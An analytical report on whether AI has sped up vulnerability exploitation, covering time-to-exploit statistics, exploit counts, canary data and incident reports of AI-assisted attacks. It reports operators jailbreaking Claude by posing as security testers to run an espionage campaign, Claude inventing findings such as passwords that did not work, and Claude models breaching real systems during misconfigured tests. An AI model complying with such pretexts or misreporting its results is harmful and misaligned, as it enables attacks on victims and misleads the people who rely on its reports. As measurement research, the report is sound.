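*The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that an AI research agent called Hacktron discovered a flaw in remote-access software from the company BeyondTrust. Google's threat researchers saw one group of attackers exploit it within four days of disclosure and five more groups within seven. The people who found the flaw used AI, but nothing in the account shows that the attackers did, though people who believe AI helps attackers sometimes cite such cases.

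Time to exploit is the interval between two of the seven dates, and publishers choose different pairs. Rapid7 (2026), a security company, measures from a flaw's publication to its listing in CISA's catalogue. *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) measures from CVE publication to the earliest evidence of an attack. Mandiant, the part of Google that investigates break-ins, measures from the patch to the first attack. The Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks time to exploit, measures from CVE publication to the earliest date in any of its sources, which include collections of exploit code.

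Suppose a software maker releases a patch on day 0. The CVE entry appears on day 2, somebody posts exploit code on day 3, the first attack comes on day 6, and CISA lists the flaw on day 16. The four methods then give four answers for the same flaw:

| Publisher | Starting date | End date | Time to exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero Day Clock | CVE publication | Exploit code | 1 day |
| Garrity (VulnCheck) | CVE publication | First attack | 4 days |
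| Mandiant | Patch | First attack | 6 days |
| Rapid7 | CVE publication | CISA listing | 14 days |

If an investigator later finds traces of an attack from 20 days before the patch, Mandiant's figure changes to −20 days and VulnCheck's to −22 days, while Rapid7's stays at 14 days.

### What the headline figures measure

Rapid7 reports that the median time until CISA listed a flaw fell from 8.5 days in 2024 to 5.0 days in 2025, and the mean fell from 61.0 to 28.5 days. It included only flaws of high or critical severity. These times would also shrink if CISA processed its evidence faster while attackers kept the same pace.

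Rapid7 also reports twentyfold growth in the number of exploited flaws, from 7 in 2022 to 146 in 2025. The 2022 figure is too low to be a plausible baseline. *A review of zero-day in-the-wild exploits in 2023* (Stone and Sadowski, 2024) reports that Google observed 97 zero-days in 2023, over 50% more than in 2022, which puts Google's 2022 count at a little over 60. Rapid7 leaves out less severe flaws, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference, and its records for 2022 were probably incomplete.

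Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates that the mean time to exploit in 2025 was −7 days, meaning that the first attack came, on average, a week before the patch. The mean was 63 days in 2018 and −1 day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

Because the mean combines zero-days and n-days, a negative value doesn't show that attackers now exploit a typical new flaw before its patch. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* reports that Mandiant's 2023 sample contained 97 zero-days and 41 n-days, and that the mean was 5 days. If attackers always reached zero-days 20 days before the patch and n-days 30 days after it, the mean would be 5 days with equal numbers of each but −5 days with 70% zero-days, even though no attacker had become faster. The share of zero-days could also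 rise because investigators got better at spotting them, which Help Net Security mentions as a possible reason for the large number in 2023.

The timing also weakens the case that AI caused the decline. Most of the fall, from 63 days to 5, had happened by 2023, and even in early 2024 the best models failed most of UK AISI's apprentice-level hacking tasks. Kutscher writes that AI was not the direct cause of breaches in 2025 and that most successful intrusions still came from basic human and systemic failures.

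VulnCheck's median fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Garrity takes this to mean that flaws are reaching the catalogue much faster. The full version of the study, VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), gives the ages of the flaws that attackers were first known to exploit in each period:

| Time from CVE publication to first known attack | All of 2025 | January to June 2026 |
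|---|---|---|
| Attack on or before the day of publication | 256 | 116 |
| 1 to 31 days | 80 | 75 |
| 32 to 365 days | 228 | 156 |
| More than a year | 320 | 148 |
| Total | 884 | 495 |

Flaws more than a year old made up 36% of the total in 2025 and 30% in 2026, and that drop alone lowers the median. Without those flaws, the median for both periods is in the 1-to-31-day group, about a third of the way through it in 2025 and about three-quarters of the way through it in 2026. The typical delay for newer flaws therefore probably got longer, although the headline suggests it got shorter.

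The average age of exploited flaws can fall even if attackers' behaviour does not change. When the number of published flaws surges, a larger share of all known flaws is new, so attackers who treat each flaw as before will exploit newer flaws on average.

### The Zero Day Clock dispute

The Zero Day Clock presents the boldest version of the trend. According to the site, the typical time to exploit fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 1.6 days in 2026, with a forecast average of one minute by 2028. Well-known security figures, including Schneier, signed its call to action. In March 2026, Jericho published a long critique, *Zero Day Clock*. Jericho is the pen name of a researcher who has a competing interest, since they work on VulnDB, a commercial database that competes with the Clock's sources, but the critique gives reasons that readers can check.

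Jericho's main complaint is that the Zero Day Clock's definition changes from page to page. The front page gave the time from "CVE disclosure" to confirmed exploitation, while another page gave the time from public disclosure to the availability of an exploit, so both the start and end dates differed. Jericho also quotes a disclaimer that demonstration code on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, does not count towards the calculation. Yet the Clock's methodology page lists the creation dates of GitHub repositories among the sources for that calculation. Either the rule changed or the two descriptions conflict.

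If GitHub dates do count, AI can distort the result without helping attackers. VulnCheck's staff review exploit code that people post online, and *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) describes a large number of AI-generated fakes. Many repositories contain only an AI-written summary or an empty placeholder. The share of GitHub submissions that VulnCheck accepts as real fell from about 51% to 45% in 2026. Anyone can create such a repository within minutes of a disclosure, so an indicator that relies on unchecked exploit code is very easy to manipulate.

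The early data are also sparse, because almost nobody kept systematic records of exploited flaws in 2018. Jericho points out that VulnCheck did not exist until 2021. When few people are looking for attacks, they notice them late or not at all, so the recorded delays look long and then shrink as more people look. The Clock uses about 3,500 pairs of flaws and exploits, and its data are least reliable for the oldest years.

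CVE dates cause further trouble because they record when an entry appeared, which can be years after the public learned of the flaw. In the most extreme example, a flaw disclosed in 1983 has a CVE number from 1999. If an attack comes after disclosure but before the CVE entry, an ordinary n-day can look like a zero-day. The Zero Day Clock acknowledges that CISA's dates can cause the same error, because CISA gives the day it lists a flaw but not the time. If a CVE entry appears at 2 p.m. and CISA lists the flaw the same day, a computer that reads CISA's date as midnight will place the exploit 14 hours before disclosure.

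These errors could explain the largest discrepancy in the dispute. For 2024, the Clock counted 320 zero-days and VulnDB counted 89. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) gives Google's count for that year as 78, which is much closer to VulnDB's count than to the Clock's. It defines a zero-day as a flaw that attackers exploited before a patch was publicly available. There is a similar gap for 2025, when VulnCheck's table lists 256 flaws attacked on or before the day of CVE publication and Google counted 90 zero-days.

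The one-minute forecast is doubtful even on the Clock's own numbers. An exponential curve through 2.3 years in 2018 and 1.6 days in 2026 reaches about eight hours in 2028. A fitted exponential also keeps falling towards zero whatever happens. Jericho concedes that, without the raw data, nobody can prove how much of the decline is an artefact, and that AI could still sharply reduce the time attackers need to write exploits. The Clock isn't good evidence that AI has already done so.

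### Why the newest flaws look fastest

Even when all of a publisher's dates are correct, its data can contain an error that statisticians call truncation. Recently disclosed flaws have had little time to be exploited, so the data do not yet include any exploitation that will come long after disclosure.

Suppose a software maker discloses 100 flaws on the same day. Attackers exploit 50 of them on day 5 and the other 50 at an even pace over 1,000 days. The true mean time from disclosure to exploitation is (50 × 5 + 50 × 500) ÷ 100, or about 252 days. An analyst who looks after only 100 days will see the 50 fast cases and 5 of the slow ones, which took an average of 50 days, and will calculate a mean of (50 × 5 + 5 × 50) ÷ 55, or about 9 days.

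| Days since disclosure | Flaws exploited so far | Apparent mean |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55 | 9 days |
| 365 | 68 | 52 days |
| 1,000 | 100 | 252 days |

If another 100 flaws with the same pattern had been disclosed three years earlier, the analyst would report that time to exploit had fallen from 252 days to 9, even though the two groups differed only in how long they had been observed. Any chart that groups flaws by year of disclosure and runs up to the present will slope downwards for this reason, unless the data are adjusted for observation time.

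We can fix this by giving every flaw the same follow-up window. We choose a period such as 31 days, include only flaws that have been public for at least that long, and count those that attackers exploited within that period. In the example, the count is about 51 whether we check after 100 days or 1,000.

CPO Magazine reports Mandiant's finding that attackers exploited 12% of 2023's n-days within a day, 29% within a week and 56% within a month. Those figures are a usable baseline. The magazine also reports that only two n-days took longer than six months, compared with at least a quarter in earlier years. That comparison is much weaker, because attackers had had more time to exploit the older flaws.

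Using equal windows, VulnCheck found that attackers exploited roughly 200 flaws within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, in line with 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025. Garrity concludes that early exploitation is holding steady despite a sharp rise in published flaws. This count is probably the best single piece of evidence for the sceptics in these records, and it could serve as a criterion for a bet.

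The count is less steady than it looks, though. The earlier figures must each cover half a year, because VulnCheck's age table shows 336 such flaws for all of 2025. If one half had 194, the other had only about 140. Because the count can vary that much within a year, it would have to rise well above 200 to indicate a real increase. Evidence of attacks also arrives late, so the latest figure will probably grow.

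The total also combines two groups that AI might affect differently. Attackers who exploit a flaw on or before the day its CVE entry is published cannot have learned of it from that entry. Those who start 1 to 31 days later may have used the entry, the patch or posted code, so any help from AI in reading patches should appear in this second group. It accounted for 80 flaws in 2025 and 75 in the first half of 2026, so the monthly rate nearly doubled.

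Some of that rise reflects a larger supply of flaws. VulnCheck reports 45% more CVE entries in the first half of 2026 than in the preceding six months. If early attacks had grown in proportion, there would have been about 58 instead of 75. A gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in nine. The figures are therefore consistent with faster attacks on n-days but are far from proving that attacks got faster.

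### Counting exploited flaws

Counts avoid some of the trouble with dates because an analyst only needs to know that an attack happened in a given period. The most striking counts are in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (September 2026). Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, reports that attackers exploited an average of 10.5 flaws a month in 2025 and 18 a month from January to August 2026. Zero-days rose from 8 a month to 11. The article's subheading gives the growth in exploitation as almost 100%, but the monthly averages imply about 70%.

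The underlying totals are 127 exploited flaws in 2025 and 141 in the first eight months of 2026, or 268 in 20 months. If the true rate had not changed, about 40% of these, or 107, would be expected in the eight months of 2026. For independent events, the probability of a count at least as far from 107 as 141 is below one in ten thousand. The same calculation for zero-days, with roughly 90 in each period, gives a probability of between 1% and 3%.

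But attackers often combine several flaws into a chain, so exploited flaws are not independent events. Charrier and colleagues found multiple chains in 2025 that used three or more flaws, and one such campaign can add three to the count. Google's annual zero-day totals since 2021 are 106, a little over 60, 100, 78 and 90, which vary nearly twice as much as independent events would. If the margins of error are widened to match, the probability of seeing a rise like this by chance is about 2% for all exploited flaws and roughly 20% for zero-days. The overall increase is probably real, but the increase in zero-days could be ordinary fluctuation.

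Late revisions are unlikely to reverse this. Google first counted 97 zero-days for 2023 and later raised the figure to 100. SecurityWeek's *Google Tracked 75 Zero-Days in 2024* gives Google's original total for 2024, which is now 78. Investigators keep finding old attacks, so counts for the latest period tend to be too low at first.

Most of the growth came from n-days. Greig (2026), in *Google*, quotes the researchers as saying it is "possible" that attackers find it easier to use AI to analyse patches and announcements than to discover new zero-days. The counts do not test this hypothesis. In May 2026, Google also reported a zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI, which is direct evidence of an AI-built attack but cannot by itself explain the growth.

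Growth in n-days can raise Mandiant's mean time to exploit even if attackers are no slower. Zero-days made up about 76% of the exploited flaws in Google's count in 2025 and 61% in 2026. If attackers still exploited zero-days 20 days before the patch and n-days 30 days after it, as in the earlier example, the mean would rise from −8 days to about zero. Time to exploit would appear to have lengthened even though attackers exploited more flaws of both kinds that year.

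The number of exploited flaws that Google rates as high-risk rose much faster than Google's other figures, from 28 in 2025 to 75 in the first eight months of 2026, a fourfold increase in the monthly rate. That increase is too large to dismiss as chance. However, Google assigns these ratings by its own criteria, so the figure is harder for outsiders to check and easier for Google to change than a plain count of exploited flaws.

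Other catalogues show slower growth. Additions to CISA's catalogue rose 37% in a year while published CVEs rose 105%, according to Talos, the threat intelligence unit of the network company Cisco (Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*). VulnCheck's monthly rate was only 12% higher in the first half of 2026 than in 2025. The periods differ, and VulnCheck's larger catalogue includes many flaws in add-ons for the website software WordPress, which Google may not track. All three counts rose, but a bet that exploitation would rise by at least half would have won only on Google's data.

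### Shares and counts

Sceptics often point out that attackers use a tiny and shrinking share of known flaws. Google found attacks on only one in 431 of the flaws disclosed in 2026. VulnCheck's ratio of newly exploited flaws to newly published ones fell from 2.7% in late 2023 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026. Microsoft's monthly patches covered about 100 flaws a month before June 2026, then 975 in September and 1,415 in October. When Hinton reported these figures, attackers had exploited only three of the September flaws and one of the October flaws.

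The share of flaws that attackers exploit can stay flat or even fall while the number they exploit grows. If attackers exploit 1% of 5,000 flaws a month, they exploit 50. If the total doubles and the share stays at 1%, they exploit 100, and defenders face twice as many dangerous flaws. In the first half of 2026, the number of newly exploited flaws in VulnCheck's catalogue rose by 10% from the previous six months, but the ratio of these flaws to CVE entries fell because CVE entries rose by 45%.

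The share also depends heavily on which flaws people give CVE numbers. If researchers use AI to report thousands of trivial flaws, the share falls even though attackers are no less capable. Someone could also deliberately make the threat look smaller by publishing more CVE entries.

The same care is needed with a figure that VulnCheck and its readers have used to argue that AI-found flaws are no more dangerous than others. Garrity identified 1,061 flaws credited to AI-assisted discovery and found evidence of attacks on 14, or 1.3%, which he compares with 1.4% for all flaws. But the 1.4% is the number of flaws newly exploited in the period, including those published years ago, divided by the number published in the period. Without the 148 exploited flaws that were more than a year old, it falls to at most 1%. With only 14 cases, the true rate for AI-found flaws could plausibly be anywhere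 from 0.7% to 2.2%. The data cannot show whether AI-found flaws are more dangerous than others, less dangerous or the same.

Google's figures suggest that flaws discovered by AI may be more serious on average. Half of the flaws it judged to be probably discovered by AI would let an attacker run code remotely on the victim's machine, compared with 26% of the others. Its researchers attribute this largely to the choice of targets, since research programmes tend to aim AI tools at sensitive systems. They also warn that public data undercount AI discoveries because CVE entries have no standard label for them.

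A bigger limitation is that researchers and companies found and reported most of the 1,061 flaws. An attacker who finds a flaw with AI has no reason to claim credit. The 1.3% therefore reflects what happens to defenders' discoveries, and a low figure would be unsurprising whether or not attackers were getting substantial help.

### Defenders' discoveries as a confound

Project Glasswing, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, is the best-known effort to find flaws with AI before attackers do. Anthropic said Claude had made 23,019 findings. By the time of Garrity's study, the project's public ledger held 1,611 entries, 126 findings had become published CVEs, and attackers had exploited one of those. The ledger had not grown since its launch in May, although more than 150 findings had passed their disclosure deadline. Garrity concludes that the evidence so far doesn't justify the hype.

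A low number of attacks on these flaws has at least two possible explanations. Most of the flaws may be unimportant, or defenders may have repaired the important ones in time. The low number is good evidence that mass discovery by defenders does not immediately lead to mass exploitation, but poor evidence about what an attacker could do with a model of similar ability.

Discoveries by defenders can increase the number of exploited flaws. Each patch and CVE entry reveals a weakness that many organisations have not yet repaired, so more patches mean more potential n-days, even for attackers who don't use AI. Discoveries can also reduce the number. If defenders find a flaw that a spy agency was saving for later, one potential zero-day disappears, which is the outcome Mozilla hopes for.

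Which effect is stronger depends on what limits attackers. If they are short of usable flaws, doubling the supply should lead to many more attacks. Talos argues that they already have enough, since they need only enough working flaws to reach their targets and can reuse the same ones against many organisations. Microsoft's figures support Talos, because ten times as many patches did not bring nearly ten times as many exploited flaws, at least within weeks. But Google's count did rise, so the larger supply may have had some effect.

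Slow patching is another confound. The median time organisations take to install a patch rose from 32 days to 43, according to an annual study of breaches by the telecoms company Verizon (Tenable, 2026). This gives attackers 11 more days in which an n-day is worth using. Defenders' AI may have caused the delay, because administrators now have many more patches to install.

The number of exploited flaws would probably have risen whether or not AI helped attackers. Suppose a reader thinks the rise was 80% likely if attackers gain a lot from AI and 50% likely if they gain nothing. The likelihood ratio is 1.6, so a sceptic who saw a 10% chance that attackers gain a lot should raise it to about 15%. A sudden fall would have been stronger evidence, in the opposite direction, because a fall would be unlikely if attackers gained a lot.

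The rate at which new flaws are found may not keep rising. Talos says that AI tools have so far found only known kinds of flaws in decades of old code. It compares the current surge to the one after format string flaws, a type of programming error, were discovered in 2000. Reports of those flaws climbed until 2005, then declined as researchers worked through the existing code. If AI-found flaws follow the same course, growth in disclosures will confound the exploitation records less. If exploitation kept rising after disclosures levelled off, that would be much stronger evidence of uplift than a rise now.

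### What the catalogues miss

Counts of exploited flaws leave out many of the ways AI could help attackers. A KEV catalogue lists each flaw once, however many victims it is used against, so the count would not change if AI let a gang break into ten times as many companies through a single old flaw. The catalogue also excludes stolen passwords, although Rapid7 found that accounts with missing or weak multi-factor authentication, the second check after a password, were behind 43.9% of the incidents it investigated in 2025. Flat counts are therefore compatible with the faster, larger campaigns that Anthropic describes.

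The catalogues also differ in size. When Jericho compared them, CISA's had 1,536 entries, VulnCheck's 4,621 and VulnDB's 6,810. A larger catalogue isn't necessarily more accurate. Jericho had once audited VulnCheck's and found dozens of entries that did not belong.

Changes in who reports attacks can look like changes in the attacks themselves. VulnCheck recorded many more exploited flaws from 2024 onwards, which Garrity links to three companies that began assigning CVE numbers to WordPress add-ons on a large scale. One of them, Patchstack, was the first to report 70 of the 495 flaws newly exploited in the first half of 2026, while CISA was first for 19. If Patchstack closed or doubled its staff, VulnCheck's total could change by more than it did between 2025 and 2026.

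Changes in detection also affect the count. Charrier and colleagues say researchers uncovered more complete chains of flaws in 2025 than before, which raises the count. They also think people who attack web browsers have become better at hiding, which lowers it. If defenders use AI to search their records for intrusions, the count would rise further, and nobody outside the security companies can measure by how much.

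Canary networks deal with part of this problem. Researchers put real, vulnerable systems on the internet and record who attacks them, so they do not have to wait for a victim to notice and report an intrusion. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck's canaries recorded attacks on 61 newly exploited flaws, and only 12 of those appeared in CISA's catalogue.

A case from November 2026 shows that CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws can omit a flaw for weeks after attacks on it begin. OpenEMR is free medical records software used by an estimated 100,000 medical providers. VulnCheck, one of the organisations that can issue CVE numbers, published a batch of OpenEMR flaws on 8 November and set up canaries running the software in seven countries. The first attacks came the next day. By 27 November the canaries had recorded 1,053 attacks on eight flaws, as Baines (2026) reports in *OpenEMR Electronic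 Health Record Platform Under Siege*. On 4 December, CISA's catalogue still listed none of the eight.

The lag in CISA's catalogue is a serious weakness, but canaries have weaknesses too. They attract attackers who scan the internet for easy targets, and will rarely detect a spy agency that picks its victims carefully. In the OpenEMR case, VulnCheck published the flaws, deployed the canaries and added the results to its own catalogue. Nothing suggests bad faith, but a company that controls all three steps can raise its count by deploying more canaries. Counts from different years would be much easier to compare if they came from a network that kept the same number and types of systems.

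Canaries record exactly what the attackers did, but not what helped them do it. All 1,053 attacks came from 12 internet addresses, and Baines describes the tools behind them as purpose-built "or AI-built". One attacker stole the database password, installed a test file for controlling the server and checked that it worked in under four minutes. An AI agent could work that fast, but so could a script written beforehand.

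## Incident reports and AI developers' threat reports

In incident reports, AI developers and security companies try to show whether AI helped the attacker, which canary records do not show. They describe particular attacks, explain how they know AI was involved, and sometimes estimate how much it helped. These reports contain the most detailed public evidence of how attackers use AI, but nearly all of them cover cases that the publisher selected.

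### How investigators infer that AI took part

The clearest evidence comes from the logs of companies that run models. A provider can read what a user asked for, what the model did and how fast the requests arrived, but it often cannot check what happened on the victim's network. Logs can also point to the wrong person. Anthropic describes a political activist who ran a month-long hacking campaign entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that let software use a model, so the traffic seemed to come from the keys' rightful owners. No provider can see work done on a rival's model or on the attacker's own computer.

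Malicious software sometimes contains traces of AI. The strongest evidence is code that contacts a model while the program runs. Google's analysts examined an Android program that does this. It had a fixed prompt and the name of a Gemini model written into it, which are hard to explain unless the program was built to use a model. Coding style is much weaker evidence. Models tend to write long explanatory comments and tidy layouts, but programmers everywhere now use AI and attackers copy other people's code, so the style shows only that a model probably wrote some of the text. An attacker can also delete the comments in seconds.

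Some attackers leave their own systems exposed, and the files found there can reveal their whole working method. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* mentions two such finds. Gambit Security obtained the instructions and project files that an attacker had given to Claude Code, and Check Point used internal documents to reconstruct how another attacker had written malware with AI. However, such files come from people careless enough to expose them, and they may describe plans that never worked.

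Speed is the least reliable sign of AI's role in an attack, because ordinary scripts also work faster than people. It is stronger evidence when the requests go to the model itself, since nobody can type several requests a second. Even then, it doesn't show that conventional software would have done the job worse.

All this evidence concerns use. To show uplift, an investigator also needs a baseline.

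### The espionage campaign of 2025

The best-known case comes from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In September 2025, the company detected what it believes was a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code to target about 30 organisations. It confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. They connected it to ordinary open-source hacking tools and ran many copies in parallel, while people approved the main steps.

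Anthropic estimates that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work, based on the pace, volume and pattern of requests. That figure is uncertain because there is no obvious unit of work. In one of the company's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours and the human for five to twenty minutes. Measured by time, people did about 3–5% of the work in those stages. But they also built the framework and chose the targets, which would raise their share of the whole campaign.

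Even an exact share would not measure uplift, because someone who runs a conventional scanning program also leaves almost all the probing to software. Measuring uplift would require estimating how much this well-resourced group would have achieved without Claude, and Anthropic offers no such estimate. Anthropic does give a reason for caution, reporting that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work. The operators therefore had to check its results.

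Several security experts were unimpressed by Anthropic's announcement. In heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, the researcher Daniel Card calls it "a marketing stunt". Kevin Beaumont objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let defenders check their own systems. Dan Tentler, the founder of Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get models to do what nobody else could. The Stack reports that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies from competitors.

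Beaumont's objection was the strongest, because without such traces outsiders could not confirm the victims or the results. Anthropic later published such traces for several of its September 2026 cases. Tentler's doubt now looks weaker, because Sperisen and colleagues found that by early 2026 a publicly available agent could complete every attack in RAND's tests. That finding makes Anthropic's account more plausible but does not confirm it, since the models of September 2025 were weaker and the test networks had no defenders. LeCun's point about motive is a reason to want outside checks.

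### The zero-day exploit of May 2026

Google reported a zero-day exploit in May 2026. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), criminals planned to use it on a large scale against a popular tool for administering computer systems. The exploit bypassed the second login check, but the attacker still needed a valid username and password. Google alerted the tool's maker, which issued a patch.

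Google does not believe the criminals used Gemini, so it had no logs of the work. It relied on the exploit's code, which contained tutorial-style explanations, a textbook layout and an invented severity score. Google concluded from these signs with "high confidence" that a model had helped the criminals find and exploit the flaw.

There is good evidence that a model wrote the code, since a criminal has little reason to make up a severity score for a private tool. The evidence that a model also found the flaw is weaker, because a person could have found it and then asked a model to write the program. Google argues that the flaw was a contradiction in the software's logic, which models are good at noticing and conventional scanners tend to miss. But people also find such flaws by reading code, so Google's argument is suggestive at best.

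Google says it "may have prevented" the criminals from using the exploit. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) adds that the criminals' own mistakes probably hindered them. The case therefore shows an attempted attack with AI, but not a successful one. It also doesn't establish uplift, because attackers had other ways to get zero-days before Google linked any to AI.

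John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's threat group, told SiliconANGLE that for every zero-day his team can trace to AI, "there are probably many more out there". He may well be right, since a careful attacker would remove the signs. But his claim is hard to test, because we would see no traces whether attackers were hiding their use of AI or not using it at all.

### Stronger cases from 2026

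Some later accounts are more useful because they say how many targets the attackers tried as well as how many they breached.

One came from a security researcher who watched a Chinese-speaking hacker for about two weeks. Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026) reports that the hacker broke into websites belonging to more than 100 companies. Beinsure's *Cyber hackers use autonomous AI agents to breach over 100 company websites* (2026) says the campaign attacked over 1,200 sites and that some successful intrusions cost roughly $50. Anthropic's September 2026 cases include two more with usable numbers: the activist with the stolen keys and a Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates.

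| Case | Targets | Known successes |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | About 30 organisations | "A handful" |
| Activist with stolen keys, 2026 | 42 organisations | At least 14 |
| Group including two students, 2026 | About 50 organisations | 3 described |
| Website campaign, 2026 | Over 1,200 sites | More than 100 companies |

The success rates are not comparable, because breaking into a government is harder than breaking into a neglected website. None of these cases has a measured baseline, but researchers could create one for the website campaign by building copies of a random sample of the sites and attacking them with a conventional scanner. If the scanner got into 2% and the agents had got into 8%, the uplift ratio would be 4.

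The activist's case is probably the best evidence of uplift in Anthropic's collection. One French-speaking person got into at least 14 organisations, including some connected to European political parties, and built a search engine holding tens of millions of stolen personal records. Anthropic says that a year earlier such campaigns would have needed many skilled operators. This is a plausible expert estimate, but the company had no comparison group. Lone activists have also done serious damage before. The hacker known as Phineas Fisher claimed sole credit for breaking into the surveillance company Hacking Team in 2015.

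The case also shows how easily people could argue about the wording of a bet. Anthropic writes that none of the operations it reports depended on an entirely novel technique, yet it says the activist exploited a "previously undocumented" weakness in the website software WordPress. Both statements can be true if the weakness was a new example of a familiar kind. But people on opposite sides of a bet about the first "novel technique" could each claim to have won.

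Other cases use speed as evidence that AI helped. In *AI Agents Breached an Enterprise Network in 10 Hours*, Abdullahi (2026) reports that Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated an intrusion in which AI agents helped an attacker do weeks of work in under ten hours. This account at least includes a baseline, but the "weeks" seem to describe intrusions in general, and a slow intruder may be waiting for a good moment or working on several victims at once.

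In November 2026, Google announced what it believes was the first attack that AI carried out without any human involvement. Otto (2026) explains in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that the system continuously compared widely used software before and after each patch, worked out what the patch had fixed, wrote an exploit and launched it. The evidence came from code comments and from victim data on one of the attackers' servers. The victim data pointed to French websites.

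This is direct evidence that attackers use AI to study patches, which Google's researchers had earlier called only "possible". It shows that the labour needed for such an attack can fall close to zero, but not how many extra victims result. Otto also reports that hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days of two October patches, and that most did not work and were probably AI-generated.

In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described "productivity gains" for attackers, and by November the same team was describing unattended attacks. The team presumably had similar access throughout, so this shift is modest evidence that attackers really changed how they work. It is little help in judging how common the new methods are, because a single case is enough to report a "first".

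### Trends in banned accounts

Anthropic has also published a larger dataset. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gives each of the 832 accounts banned for cyber misuse a risk score from 0 to 100. The share of accounts with medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year studied to 56% in the second.

Guru and colleagues chose the accounts because Anthropic knew enough about what the users had done, so they are not a random sample. The researchers acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. For detection alone to explain it, Anthropic would need to have become about two and a half times as likely to catch a riskier user, relative to a low-risk one. That is a large change for six months, so detection probably does not explain the whole rise, but outsiders cannot check this.

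The score also measures how worrying an account's activity is, and Guru and colleagues say it does not predict whether an attack will succeed. Sceptics can point to their finding that only 54 of the 832 users (6.5%) had the model help them move from one computer to another inside a victim's network. Most wanted help with preparation, especially writing malicious software.

### What the public tallies count

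Several organisations collect incidents from many publishers, which makes the record broader but ties it to what the press covers.

The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system played a part. Its editors group the press reports about each event into one entry, which limits double counting. But the database covers every kind of AI harm, from car crashes to faulty hiring software, so its total does not measure misuse by attackers.

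The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that gathers news articles automatically and uses AI to write the summaries and explain the classifications. Its two entries on Google's May 2026 announcement of an AI-developed zero-day exploit show how this can go wrong. OECD's *Google Detects First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit in Major Cyberattack Attempt* (2026) records the case as an incident, although Google may have stopped the attack before it began. OECD's *Google Detects First AI-Generated Zero-Day Attack Code Used by State-Backed Hackers* (2026) records the case again on the same date and wrongly attributes the exploit to state-backed groups from North Korea, China and Russia. Google attributed it to criminals, though its report discussed state-backed groups elsewhere.

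The monitor also lists "hazards", which need not involve any event. OECD's *AI Predicted to Drive Sophisticated Cybersecurity Threats by 2026* is an entry about a forecast by the credit-data company Experian. It has four copies of essentially the same article attached, so anyone counting articles would count the forecast four times.

Press attention alone can therefore create a trend in the number of entries. Suppose there are 50 attacks a year. In the first year, journalists cover half of them, and each covered attack produces an average of 1.2 entries, for a total of 30. In the second year, AI is a bigger story, so journalists cover 80% of the attacks, and each covered attack produces an average of 1.5 entries. The total doubles to 60, although the number of attacks has not changed.

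Miessler (2026), in *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using*, introduced a more careful tally. His site, *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), treats each attack operation as one entry and grades the evidence that AI took part. By 17 November 2026, it listed 289 attacks:

| Year | Attacks listed | AI did some of the attack work itself |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | – |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 (16%) |
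| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 (45%) |

The site rates AI involvement as confirmed in 146 cases, strong in 110 and suspected in 33. A "confirmed" grade can rest on a statement by the AI provider or the main investigator, so it does not necessarily mean that anyone else has checked the claim. Only 57 of the 289 attacks have reports from two or more independent publishers.

A single publisher can also change the yearly totals. Five of the 27 entries for 2024 date from February, when OpenAI and Microsoft jointly announced that they had shut out five state-linked groups. The growing share of attacks in which AI did some of the work is more informative than the total, because more press coverage would raise both the number of those attacks and the total. But journalists and security companies probably prefer stories about autonomous AI, and that preference would also raise the share.

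Incident tallies can also mix crimes with accidents. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Discloses Fourth AI Hacking Incident Involving Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models breached real companies' systems during misconfigured security tests, and no wrongdoer gained anything from the breaches.

### What companies must report by law

A legal duty to report would make the record depend less on what publishers choose to reveal. But the main AI laws would have covered few of the cases described here, and they keep most of the reported information private.

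California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Developers of the most powerful models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Misuse counts only if the harm comes from a "catastrophic risk", which the Act defines as a single event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. A cyberattack qualifies only if the model acted without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal directed an AI agent to steal $5 million, the developer would not have to report it.

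The Act exempts these reports from public-records requests. From 2027, the office must produce an anonymised, aggregated summary each year. Given the threshold, a count of zero in that summary would be weak evidence against uplift.

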